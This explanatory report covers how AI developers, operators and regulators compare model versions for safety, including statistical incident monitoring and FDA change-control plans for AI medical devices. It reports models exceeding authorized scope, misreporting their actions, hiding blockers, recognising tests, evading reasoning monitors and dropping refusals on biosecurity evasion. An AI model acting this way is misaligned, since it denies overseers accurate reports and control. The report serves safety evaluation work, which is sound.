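In September 2026, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of its behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A single overall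 score could easily have favored the new model despite these two results.

### Regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that the operator runs on every version to find what has become worse. Chishti and colleagues tested each risk separately, which helped them find failures that an average could have hidden. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that processed lists of items, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python. Their example pass marks are 95% for database code and 100% for the format of structured output. A 100% pass mark is harder to meet the more runs the operator does. A version that gets the format right 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs, but it would nearly always pass a test of 20 runs.

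SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological misuse, found a more serious regression in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with the system's biology filters switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had still refused to help people evade biosecurity screening, but the new variant rarely refused. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

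Every variant refused every time when its normal safeguards were on, so a test of the complete product would have shown no change, although one of its two layers of protection had almost disappeared. If somebody had later found a way around the filters, the model would probably have helped. Zhou likewise recommends separately testing the guardrails, the software that directs the model, and the surrounding application.

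Test suites also become less useful as models improve. In a jailbreak test for GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This makes sense for ranking models, because examples that every model passes can't distinguish them. But a regression suite should keep such examples, or at least a random sample of them, because it is meant to find new failures on easy cases.

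On the remaining examples, GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant, while the Thinking version improved. OpenAI traced part of the drop to grader errors. The rest appeared to be a real regression in how the model handled requests for help with illicit activities. The operator should therefore read a sample of the failures before withdrawing a version or dismissing a lower score.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra

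In November 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models performed similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex.

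An average over all the tests would probably have shown little change. The omissions also affect incident data, because users can't report failures they don't know about. If a new version hides twice as many of its failures, the number of recorded incidents may fall.

The remedy applies to one configuration. A record from Codex with the added instructions provides little evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra in a customer's own software, which presumably lacks those instructions. The customer could write similar ones but would have to test them.

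OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on these omissions called "Blocker Deception", as does the October update for Sol and Luna. The table of contents of OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra lists only "Coding Deception" and a test with a broken search tool. "Blocker Deception" may be a new name for an older test. If it is a new test, a fair comparison requires running it on the older model too.

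Similar scores may also hide a real worsening. In an overview quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that equal scores mean safety is getting worse. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had already written of GPT-6 Astra that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, as Transformer reports. Equal scores therefore support only the claim that the two models behave alike in situations they may recognize as tests.

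OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its own actions, but released GPT-6.2 Astra with a weakness in a similar area. The later weakness may have been milder or easier to correct. Outsiders could judge such decisions more easily if the company published beforehand how much less safe a new version could be and still be released.

### How many conversations a live comparison needs

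Tests can't establish how often a version causes rare harm in real use, so the operator has to count incidents. The latest version of the five-version chatbot had five incidents, compared with about two expected from its predecessors' record. If the expected count is 2, the Poisson formula gives a 5.3% chance of five or more incidents, which is the one-sided p-value. Allowing for uncertainty in the old versions' rate barely changes it. About one in twenty releases that were as safe as their predecessors would look at least this bad, but this doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that this version is as safe as the earlier ones.

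Small increases in the incident rate take many more conversations to detect than large ones. The table gives the approximate number of conversations needed for an 80% chance of detecting an increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level. It assumes that the old rate is 4 incidents per million conversations and that the operator knows this rate well.

| New rate per million | Conversations needed | Time at 50,000 conversations a week |
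|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 million | 140 weeks |
| 8 | 2 million | 40 weeks |
| 12 | 650,000 | 13 weeks |
| 40 | 75,000 | 1.5 weeks |

If a new version doubles the incident rate, 2 million conversations should produce about 16 incidents instead of 8. An operator that raises an alarm at 13 or more incidents has an 81% chance of catching the doubling, and a 6% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. An A/B test that measures both rates at once needs about 4.6 million conversations in each group, more than twice as many, because both counts are uncertain. But it protects the comparison from changes in who uses the system and how they use it.

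A staged rollout is therefore far more informative for a large company than for a small one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a 1% rollout would provide 2 million conversations in about three days. If a business with 50,000 conversations a week sent 5% of them to the new version, it would need 15 years to collect as many. Its rollout can still reveal a broken tool or a tenfold increase in a fairly common failure, but the business has to rely on tests and the provider for rare hazards.

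A slow rollout improves safety mainly by limiting how many incidents happen before reports arrive. Suppose a new version doubles the incident rate from 4 to 8 per million conversations, and reports take a week to arrive. If there are 500 million conversations in that week, a full release would cause 2,000 additional incidents, while a 1% rollout would cause 20. OpenAI took about a day to roll out the April update to GPT-4o, so all users had it by the time the problem was clear.

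Who gets the new version first also matters. OpenAI initially gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, and ChatGPT's paying users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web (2026). Starting with organizations can limit misuse, but the operator is unlikely to learn from their use how the model responds to a lonely teenager. To estimate the incident rate across all users, the operator needs to give the new version to a random sample of them at some stage.

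### False alarms and repeated checks

A company that releases 50 versions a year and checks each for 20 hazards makes 1,000 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, about 50 will raise a false alarm even if no version is worse. Suppose five of the comparisons involve a real doubling of the incident rate and the test detects four. Then only about 7% of the alarms are genuine, and the staff who investigate them may stop taking them seriously.

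Testing at the 0.1% level would reduce the false alarms to about one a year. But after 2 million conversations, the chance of detecting a doubling would fall to roughly a quarter, and getting back to 80% would take over 5 million conversations. The operator can do better by using the strict level only for hazards where a delay does little harm.

Checking the same version repeatedly creates more false alarms. An ordinary test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the analyst fixes the amount of data beforehand and tests once. Testing after each of ten equal batches of data, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the rate to about 19%. Operators can't reasonably wait months before looking at reports of self-harm, so they need a method that allows continuous checking.

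A sequential test does this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two possible rates explain the record so far. With an old rate of 4 per million and a feared rate of 8, the ratio after y incidents in t million conversations is

ratio = 2^y × e^(−4t).

Each incident doubles the ratio, because incidents are twice as likely at the higher rate, and use without incidents lowers it. The operator raises the alarm if the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is still 4, the ratio averages 1, even if the operator stops when it looks most alarming. A positive quantity that averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

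Five incidents in half a million conversations give a ratio of 32 × e^(−2), or 4.3, which is suspicious but well short of 20, so the operator should keep counting. If the version went on to have 20 incidents in 2 million conversations, the ratio would be about 350. On average, the alarm triggers after a little over 2 million conversations if the incident rate has doubled, and after about 140,000 if it has risen tenfold. The operator can rule out a doubling once the ratio falls to 1/20.

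### Cumulative-sum charts

The sequential test works well for a new version, but a long good record makes it slow to detect a later increase in the incident rate. After 10 million conversations and 40 incidents, the number expected at the old rate, the ratio is about 1 in 200,000. If the rate then doubled, as could happen if the provider changed a filter without telling anyone, the test would need roughly 10 million more conversations to raise an alarm.

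A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, prevents good weeks from offsetting later bad ones. Suppose the system handles a million conversations a week and normally has 4 incidents. Each week, the operator adds the number of incidents to a running score and subtracts 6, an allowance between the 4 incidents normally expected and the 8 expected if the rate doubled. If the result is below zero, the operator resets the score to zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 6.

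| Week | Incidents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 (alarm) |

No single week's count is significant at the 5% level, since eight or more incidents occur in slightly over 5% of normal weeks. But the last four weeks together have 30 incidents instead of the expected 16. The chart's score was last at zero in week 3, so the increase probably began around then, and the operator should look first at changes made at about that time.

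For a system that changes weekly, the chart should continue across releases. If it restarted with each release, it would reach 6 only if one week was terrible, and a series of small declines in safety would go unnoticed. The operator can also run a separate sequential test for each new version alongside the chart. If traffic varies, the expected count and the allowance should both vary in proportion to it. Recent weeks also need correcting for reports that haven't arrived yet, or the score will always look better than it should.

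### Setting alarm levels by severity

The alarm level sets the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. The averages below are for this example, with one million conversations a week.

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 6 | 370 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

The lower level detects a doubling about 1.4 weeks sooner. At four additional incidents a week, that prevents about six incidents each time the rate doubles, but it also causes slightly more than one additional false alarm a year. This tradeoff is clearly worthwhile if the incidents are cases of the system encouraging self-harm, but probably not if they are minor formatting errors.

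If all 20 hazards had 4 expected incidents a week, using a level of 3 for all of them would produce about 27 false alarms a year, and using a level of 6 would produce about three. Using 3 for the four most serious hazards and 6 for the other sixteen would produce about eight, which seems manageable, and the serious hazards would still get the faster alarm.

For the worst hazards, a single confirmed incident should be enough to treat the new version as less safe. If a kind of failure is supposed to happen less than once in 100 million conversations, a version that meets that target has at most a 2% chance of producing one in its first 2 million. Waiting for a second incident to improve the statistics would be hard to defend.

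The response can also depend on severity. A weak signal about a serious hazard might justify pausing the rollout at its current share while reviewers read the cases, since a pause does little harm and is easy to undo. A strong signal justifies a rollback. The operator should write these rules down before release. In April 2025, OpenAI had no rule for what to do if its expert testers' judgment conflicted with its numbers.

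### What a rollback does to the evidence

Reports of harm from a new version can keep arriving after the developer rolls it back. Someone who used GPT-4o on 26 April 2025 might not have reported harm until June, and that report would still belong to the withdrawn update. The developer should keep the withdrawn version's weights and system prompt so that it can replay such conversations later.

The recorded incident rate of a withdrawn version is also likely to be too high, because the operator stopped counting when incidents were unusually frequent. Suppose an operator withdraws any version with five or more incidents in its first half million conversations. A version with a true rate of 4 per million has a 5% chance of being withdrawn, and its recorded rate then averages 10.8 per million. After the rollback the rate will probably return to about 4, and the operator will appear to have fixed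 a problem that never existed. An improvement after a rollback is therefore weaker evidence against the new version than it appears. Replaying the same conversations on both versions is a better check, because the results don't depend on the incidents that triggered the withdrawal.

The operator should keep withdrawn versions in the history it uses for partial pooling. If it leaves them out, its releases will look safer and more alike than they are, and pooling will give the remaining versions' data too much weight.

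The restored version can usually continue its old record if every part of the configuration is the same as before, but the operator should at first treat the time after the rollback as a separate period. Users may be continuing conversations that contain the withdrawn model's replies, and that model's effects may persist in saved memories. OpenAI found that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Publicity about the rollback may also increase reports. Once the incident rate in new conversations matches the earlier record, the operator can combine the two periods. If conversations from the hours when both versions were running lack a version identifier, the operator should exclude them from both versions' counts but include their incidents in the system's total.

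## How medical device regulation handles changing AI software

The maker of an AI medical device must first agree with a regulator on some of its rules for releasing and withdrawing versions, whereas the operator of a chatbot can write its own. In the United States, the maker needs FDA authorization to sell the device and may need it again before changing the software. These devices include standalone medical software, such as a program that examines photographs of skin lesions, and software inside a machine, such as an ultrasound scanner.

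Since December 2022, federal law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorize future changes to a device together with the device itself. The maker describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and needs no new application for a change made exactly as the plan describes. The plan therefore limits in advance how far a new version may differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

### When a changed device needs a new application

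Many AI devices reach the US market through a premarket notification (510(k)), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The maker must file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for a major change in the device's intended use. Under premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices, a change generally needs a supplementary application if it affects safety or effectiveness at all. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with no predicate.

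The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change crosses the threshold. If it decides the change doesn't, it documents the change in its own files, which outsiders can't see. The phrase "could significantly affect" is open to interpretation, as is "significantly more capable" in Anthropic's policy. A plan removes some of the doubt by naming specific changes and the tests they must pass.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarize the current edition, from August 2025, in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. It has the same three-part plan, rule on comparisons and kinds of example as the 2024 edition. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials stressed that plans are optional and added that a plan applies only to the version of the device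 with which the FDA authorized it. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan therefore has to get the plan authorized again along with the changed device.

### What a plan contains

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes. For each one, the maker explains the reason, the expected effect on performance, and how often it expects to release updates. The maker also states whether people or software will carry out the change, and whether every device will get it or only those at certain hospitals. The FDA considers three kinds of change suitable: retraining that improves measured performance, new inputs such as images from another brand of scanner, and certain changes in use, such as use in a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. All must stay within the device's original intended use.

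The modification protocol describes how the maker will handle data, retrain the software, test its performance and release each update. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker chooses the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria beforehand, and also checks properties that the change was not meant to affect. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which limits the drift that accumulates over successive updates.

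The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effects. Considering the changes together is meant to catch combinations that cause problems, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The protocol is a bridging test like the one described earlier for chatbots, and the maker sets its margin in advance. The main difference is that the FDA also reviews the margin.

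### A patient monitor from retraining to release

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software for intensive care units reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the maker's plan, false alarms must fall by a statistically significant amount, and sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software detects, must not fall below the original device's by more than a non-inferiority margin.

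The example uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the original software detects 90% of episodes, gives four false alarms per patient per day, and has a margin of 2 percentage points.

1. The maker collects new recordings by the method in the plan and sets some aside for testing.
2. It retrains the model on the others.
3. It runs the original and retrained models on the same 2,000 test episodes. The original detects 1,800 (90%) and the retrained model 1,790 (89.5%). They disagree on 110 episodes, of which only the original detects 60 and only the retrained model detects 50.
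4. It calculates the loss of sensitivity, which is 0.5 points, with a standard error of √110 / 2,000, or 0.52 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.52, or about 1.4 points, which is inside the margin.
5. It checks the false alarms, which have fallen from four to three a day, a statistically significant drop.
6. It releases the new version, updates the labeling, informs users and documents the change. It does not file a new application.

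If the retrained model had detected only 1,770 episodes, missing 70 that the original detected and catching 40 that the original missed, the loss would have been 1.5 points, with an upper bound of about 2.4. The maker would have had to record the failure and keep the old version in use, even though the measured loss was smaller than the margin.

A maker could also retrain repeatedly until one model passed. A model whose true loss is exactly 2 points has a 5% chance of passing, but if the maker tests ten such models on independent data, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The FDA asks makers how they will avoid learning too much about test data they use more than once. It also accepts a repeat test if the maker finds that the cause of a failure was unrelated to the plan. An auditor should therefore ask for records of the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

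The passing result makes it reasonable to combine the old record of missed episodes with the new one, if a loss of up to 2 points is acceptable for that purpose too. In hospitals with 100,000 episodes a year, the measured loss of 0.5 points would mean 500 more missed episodes. The record of false alarms has to start again, because the maker changed the software to alter their rate.

The FDA's other examples show where the limits of a plan lie.

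| Change | Covered by the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient monitor can now predict instability before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise this | No | New application |
| The skin lesion program runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Yes | Release |
| The maker offers the skin lesion program directly to patients | No | New application |
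| The maker retrains ventilator software for a group of patients, but judges it against a different reference standard than the plan specified | The change is, the method is not | New application |

The patient version of the skin program would need a new application even if it used the same model as the version for doctors, because the users and risks would be different. The ventilator example concerns measurement, since sensitivity against one reference standard isn't comparable with sensitivity against another, just as incident counts from two detectors aren't comparable.

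According to the FDA, a maker that deviates from its plan would generally render its device "adulterated and misbranded", and selling such a device across state lines is illegal. The agency can seek a court injunction or seize the devices. A maker may choose not to make a change that the plan allows, or file a new application for it instead.

### Which version later devices are compared with

A later device may use a device with a predetermined change control plan as its predicate. The law then requires a comparison with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. Suppose the FDA clears a monitor with such a plan in January 2025, its maker updates it under the plan in July 2025 and January 2026, and a competitor applies for clearance in January 2027. The competitor has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to the January 2025 version.

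This is a sensible reference because it is the only version whose results the FDA has reviewed. For the two updates, the agency approved the method in advance and the maker judged the results. If the maker later files a new application, it should summarize the updates, but the FDA doesn't intend to recheck whether each was adequate. Once the agency clears that application, the updated version can serve as a predicate too. The reference therefore changes only after the FDA has reviewed a newer version.

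The rule makes incident data harder to use. If hospitals used the monitor steadily throughout the two years, the January 2025 version, which is the one that matters for the comparison, accounts for only a quarter of the use. If 12 incidents were reported, spread evenly over that time, three would concern that version. Three incidents are compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the competitor would have to rely mainly on tests. Adding the other nine incidents would mean pooling three versions.

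An analyst needs more than the comparison rule to decide whether to pool those incidents. An update that followed the plan has passed tests for the outcomes the plan measured. For any other hazard, the analyst has to ask the same questions as for a chatbot.

### Labels, identifiers and local versions

The FDA recommends that the labeling mention the plan and, as the maker releases updates, describe what changed, how the device now performs and how users will learn of changes. A version history is one way to do this, and if it has dates, an analyst can usually tell from an incident's date which version was available. But some makers may let hospitals postpone or refuse an update, so two hospitals can run different versions on the same day. In an appendix, the FDA therefore asks how users will see the version when they review the device's output, and how the maker will track adverse events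 "for different updates". These are the right questions, but the FDA does not require every maker to answer them.

Most medical devices also carry a unique device identifier, a code on the label. FDA guidance notes that a device that must carry one needs a new identifier for each new version or model, but it doesn't specify how much the software has to change to become a new version. Federal labeling rules define a version or model as devices whose specifications and performance, among other things, fall within limits set by the company that labels them. A maker could therefore perhaps treat several retrained models as one version if they all stayed within its limits. For combining incident data, it would be safer to record the exact software build as well, for example with a hash.

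Local adaptations create several versions at once. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the software for patients with a particular condition and tailors it to each site. Suppose 40 hospitals each use their own variant 20,000 times a year without an incident. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.4 per 100,000 uses for all 800,000 uses combined, but 15 per 100,000 for each hospital's variant. If each hospital also gets an update halfway through the year, the bound for each version doubles to 30 per 100,000.

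Partial pooling works better here than for a series of unrelated chatbot updates, since all 40 variants come from the same software and the same procedure. But each variant also has its own patients. A hospital with many incidents may have a worse variant or sicker patients, and the incident counts alone don't show which. Running one hospital's stored recordings through another hospital's variant would help separate these explanations.

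A plan can let the software retrain itself without human involvement. The FDA suggests that makers of these devices set boundaries for the automatic updates. Without such boundaries, the device could change from day to day, and an analyst would have to group versions by how much they differed from the original.

### What adverse event reports leave out

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events to the FDA. For manufacturers, these are deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices that had gone through the 510(k) process.

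The study's figure of over 98% of reports coming from fewer than five devices doesn't match its own table, in which the four largest product categories account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Four devices can't have more reports than the four largest categories combined, so their share is at most 82%. Reports are still highly concentrated, with 63% coming from a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The study doesn't have figures on how often people used each device, so these numbers don't show that the two are unusually dangerous.

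Many reports lack basic information, and the gaps are larger for AI devices than for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing dates matter most for comparing versions. Suppose hospitals use versions A and B of a device equally often, and 50 reports arrive, of which 16 (32%) have no event date. Of the dated reports, 10 are about A and 24 are about B. If all the undated reports concern A, the totals are 26 and 24, and the versions look about equally dangerous. If they all concern B, the totals are 10 and 40, and B looks four times as dangerous. Dividing the undated reports in the same proportion as the dated ones would leave B at 2.4 times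 A's rate, but that assumes reporters forget dates equally often for both versions, and they may well forget the dates of older events more often.

The date a report arrived narrows the range a little, since an undated report that arrived before B's release must concern an earlier version. A software version in the report would settle the question. Federal rules call for manufacturers to provide a model, serial, lot or other identifying number and the unique device identifier. These details reveal the software version only if the reporter supplies them and the maker changes them with each release. Manufacturers can't always fill in missing details later. In one report about the glucose monitor, the maker noted that the user had refused to help its staff investigate.

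Babic and colleagues argue that MAUDE's categories also fit some AI failures poorly. About 91% of the reports are classified as malfunctions, but a model that slowly becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed may never malfunction in the usual sense. Even the death category is unreliable, since both deaths in their data involved the glucose monitor and neither report blamed the device.

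### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls also provide safety data, but much less of it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The researchers searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for reports about each device.

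Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice in any of these sources, so someone who watched only the public databases would have missed about half of the recalled devices. Reports are still informative when they exist. Of the 77 devices that had one, 21 (27%) were recalled, compared with 2.7% of the rest. The researchers counted any report up to August 2024, so some may have been prompted by the recall.

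Devices without a clinical performance study had a recall rate of 7.8%, compared with 2.6% for those with one. Reports of usage problems, in which people had not used the software as its maker expected, were associated with an estimated 3.3 times the risk of recall, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.97 to 10.7).

The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. A device with monthly updates would have gone through about 15 versions by then. The study treats each device as a single unit, so it can't show whether the fault was in the original software or was introduced by an update a week before the recall. If updates caused many of the recalls, 458 days would greatly overstate how long the faulty software had been in use.

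### Generative AI and models the maker does not control

The usual plan assumes that the device maker controls the changes, but a maker that builds a device on another company's language model doesn't control them. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

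Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the three sources of change that the FDA's paper covers: updates by the device maker, ongoing evolution of the model, and updates by the outside company that developed the underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that prompts and other components can also change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says that an outside model can affect which questions a device refuses, how it formats its output, and how the maker tracks versions.

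The FDA holds that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, whoever developed the model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency asks how makers can detect and respond to updates made by outside model developers. Makers could use methods such as log probability tracking where the provider's interface allows it, but these methods detect a change only after it happens, when patients may already have received answers from the new model. A pinned snapshot gives the maker more control, but only over the weights and only until the provider retires the snapshot. For a device that advises on overdoses, a contract requiring notice before any change would be much safer than detecting the change afterwards.

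The FDA is also considering a voluntary master file program, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model. This could spare each device maker from obtaining details that the developer may not want to share. The program would help with incident data only if the developer updated the file whenever the model changed and also told the device makers. If only the FDA knew the date of a change, a device maker still could not assign its incidents to the right version.

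It is unclear how well a PCCP could cover replacing an outside model. In the skin lesion example, the maker doesn't control the smartphones either. The plan accepts any phone that meets a minimum camera standard and passes a test of the results. A plan could likewise require a new language model to pass certain tests. However, a few specifications describe a camera fairly well, while a new language model can behave differently in ways that nobody thought to test. The FDA's advice to list only specific changes that the maker can verify would also be hard to follow for a model that doesn't exist yet.

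The paper's options for monitoring after release include having clinicians review samples of real use, watching for declining performance and periodically repeating the pre-release tests. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* explains that the original assessment would be the baseline, and that the maker would test a modified device "against the same capabilities". Testing against that baseline can't reveal a hazard that the first tests left out.

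The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, supports the idea, arguing that it would save makers time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. This argument seems right only if monitoring can detect the failures that testing before release would have found. The current reporting system could not do this, because many reports lack dates and about half of the recalled devices had no public reports. Regularly reviewing a sample of conversations would be better, but even a large sample may contain no cases of very rare harms.

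The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In January 2025, it also issued broader draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI device (FDA, 2025). Before relying on the draft, makers should check whether a final version has replaced it.

### Rules outside the United States

Other regulators are adopting similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, published a final document on them on 6 August 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that the document covers only medical device software and has nearly the same three parts as the American plan. The forum stresses version control, so that the manufacturer and the regulator both know which version was authorized. It also warns that countries differ, for example in that some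 may let a manufacturer make minor changes to the plan itself without a new authorization, while the FDA generally expects a new application.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as one if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. The United Kingdom is still developing its approach to generative AI. British and American regulators discussed their efforts to regulate it at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

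These differences also affect incident data. An update may go live in the United States under a plan while still awaiting review elsewhere. An analyst who combines reports from several countries therefore needs to know, for each event, which version was in use in that country on that date.

### What carries over to general AI products

The most useful idea for other AI developers is to agree on the tests before making a change. A chatbot company could write a plan for system prompt edits that affect only the length and tone of answers. The plan would name the hazards to test, such as missing crisis advice, and set a margin for each. It would also require comparing each edited version with both the previous version and a fixed reference. An edit that gave the chatbot a new tool would fall outside the plan and need a fuller review. The plan would take some work to write, but the company could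 use it for dozens of edits.

The approach is harder to apply to a whole chatbot. A patient monitor has one narrow purpose, and the maker can describe most of its performance with two numbers. People use a general chatbot for legal questions, programming, companionship and much else, so no short list of acceptance criteria covers everything that could go wrong. The FDA can also reject a change for going beyond the device's intended use, but that limit is hard to define for a product that people may use for almost anything.

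A plan also covers only the changes the developer intends to make. Many of the failures in chatbots and coding assistants came from accidents, such as Anthropic's routing error and the outdated instructions that xAI's software added to Grok's prompt. Even with a good plan, a developer would need continuous monitoring and a configuration record to catch these. Chatbot developers can also make changes faster than device manufacturers. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it changed the system prompt the same night. A plan for a chatbot should allow emergency repairs and rollbacks and require testing soon afterwards, so that the developer never has to leave a dangerous version in use to follow the plan.

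Adopting a similar plan for a chatbot doesn't automatically bring the same enforcement. A device maker that ignores its plan may lose the right to sell the device, but a chatbot company that breaks a voluntary plan may face little more than criticism.

It is also too early to know how well these plans protect patients. The recall study ended in August 2024, a few months before the FDA first finalized its guidance for AI devices, and it did not analyze whether devices had plans. A better test would compare the incident rates of devices updated under plans with those of similar devices that went through a new application for each change. This comparison would require incident reports to identify the software version.

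## Reporting incidents so that others can combine them

A developer can match an incident to its own change log, but regulators, customers and researchers depend on what others report to them. A regulator can compare versions of a chatbot only if each incident report identifies the version and the regulator also knows how much each version was used. Medical device reports in the FDA's MAUDE database often lack even a date. Laws in the European Union, California and New York are now creating similar collections of reports for general AI, and most of these collections would be hard to sort by version.

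### Legal duties to report

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties, one for AI systems in high-risk uses and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline | Version requested? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Not settled (form still a draft in summer 2026) | Formally, but with little effect until December 2027 |
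| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code of practice | Yes, by the code's definition of "model" | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | Yes |
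| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. Until then, it is unclear who would have to report. The Commission had also not published its final guidance by the summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

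The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) does at least have separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realized it had to report it. An analyst could use the first date to look up the version and the others to correct for reporting delays.

Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, and the draft guidance mentions updating or replacing components (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). This protects the evidence but could delay an urgent repair like OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's system prompt. A provider that keeps a copy of every configuration could notify the authorities immediately and then make the repair without destroying evidence.

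The duty for general-purpose models matters more at present. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists nine things to report, including the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events and "the model involved". The code's glossary, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "model" as the relevant version or versions, which can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safety measures, so the definition is close to a full configuration. But it applies only "as the context requires", so a company might think it enough to write "GPT-6 Astra". The code's list doesn't include exposure.

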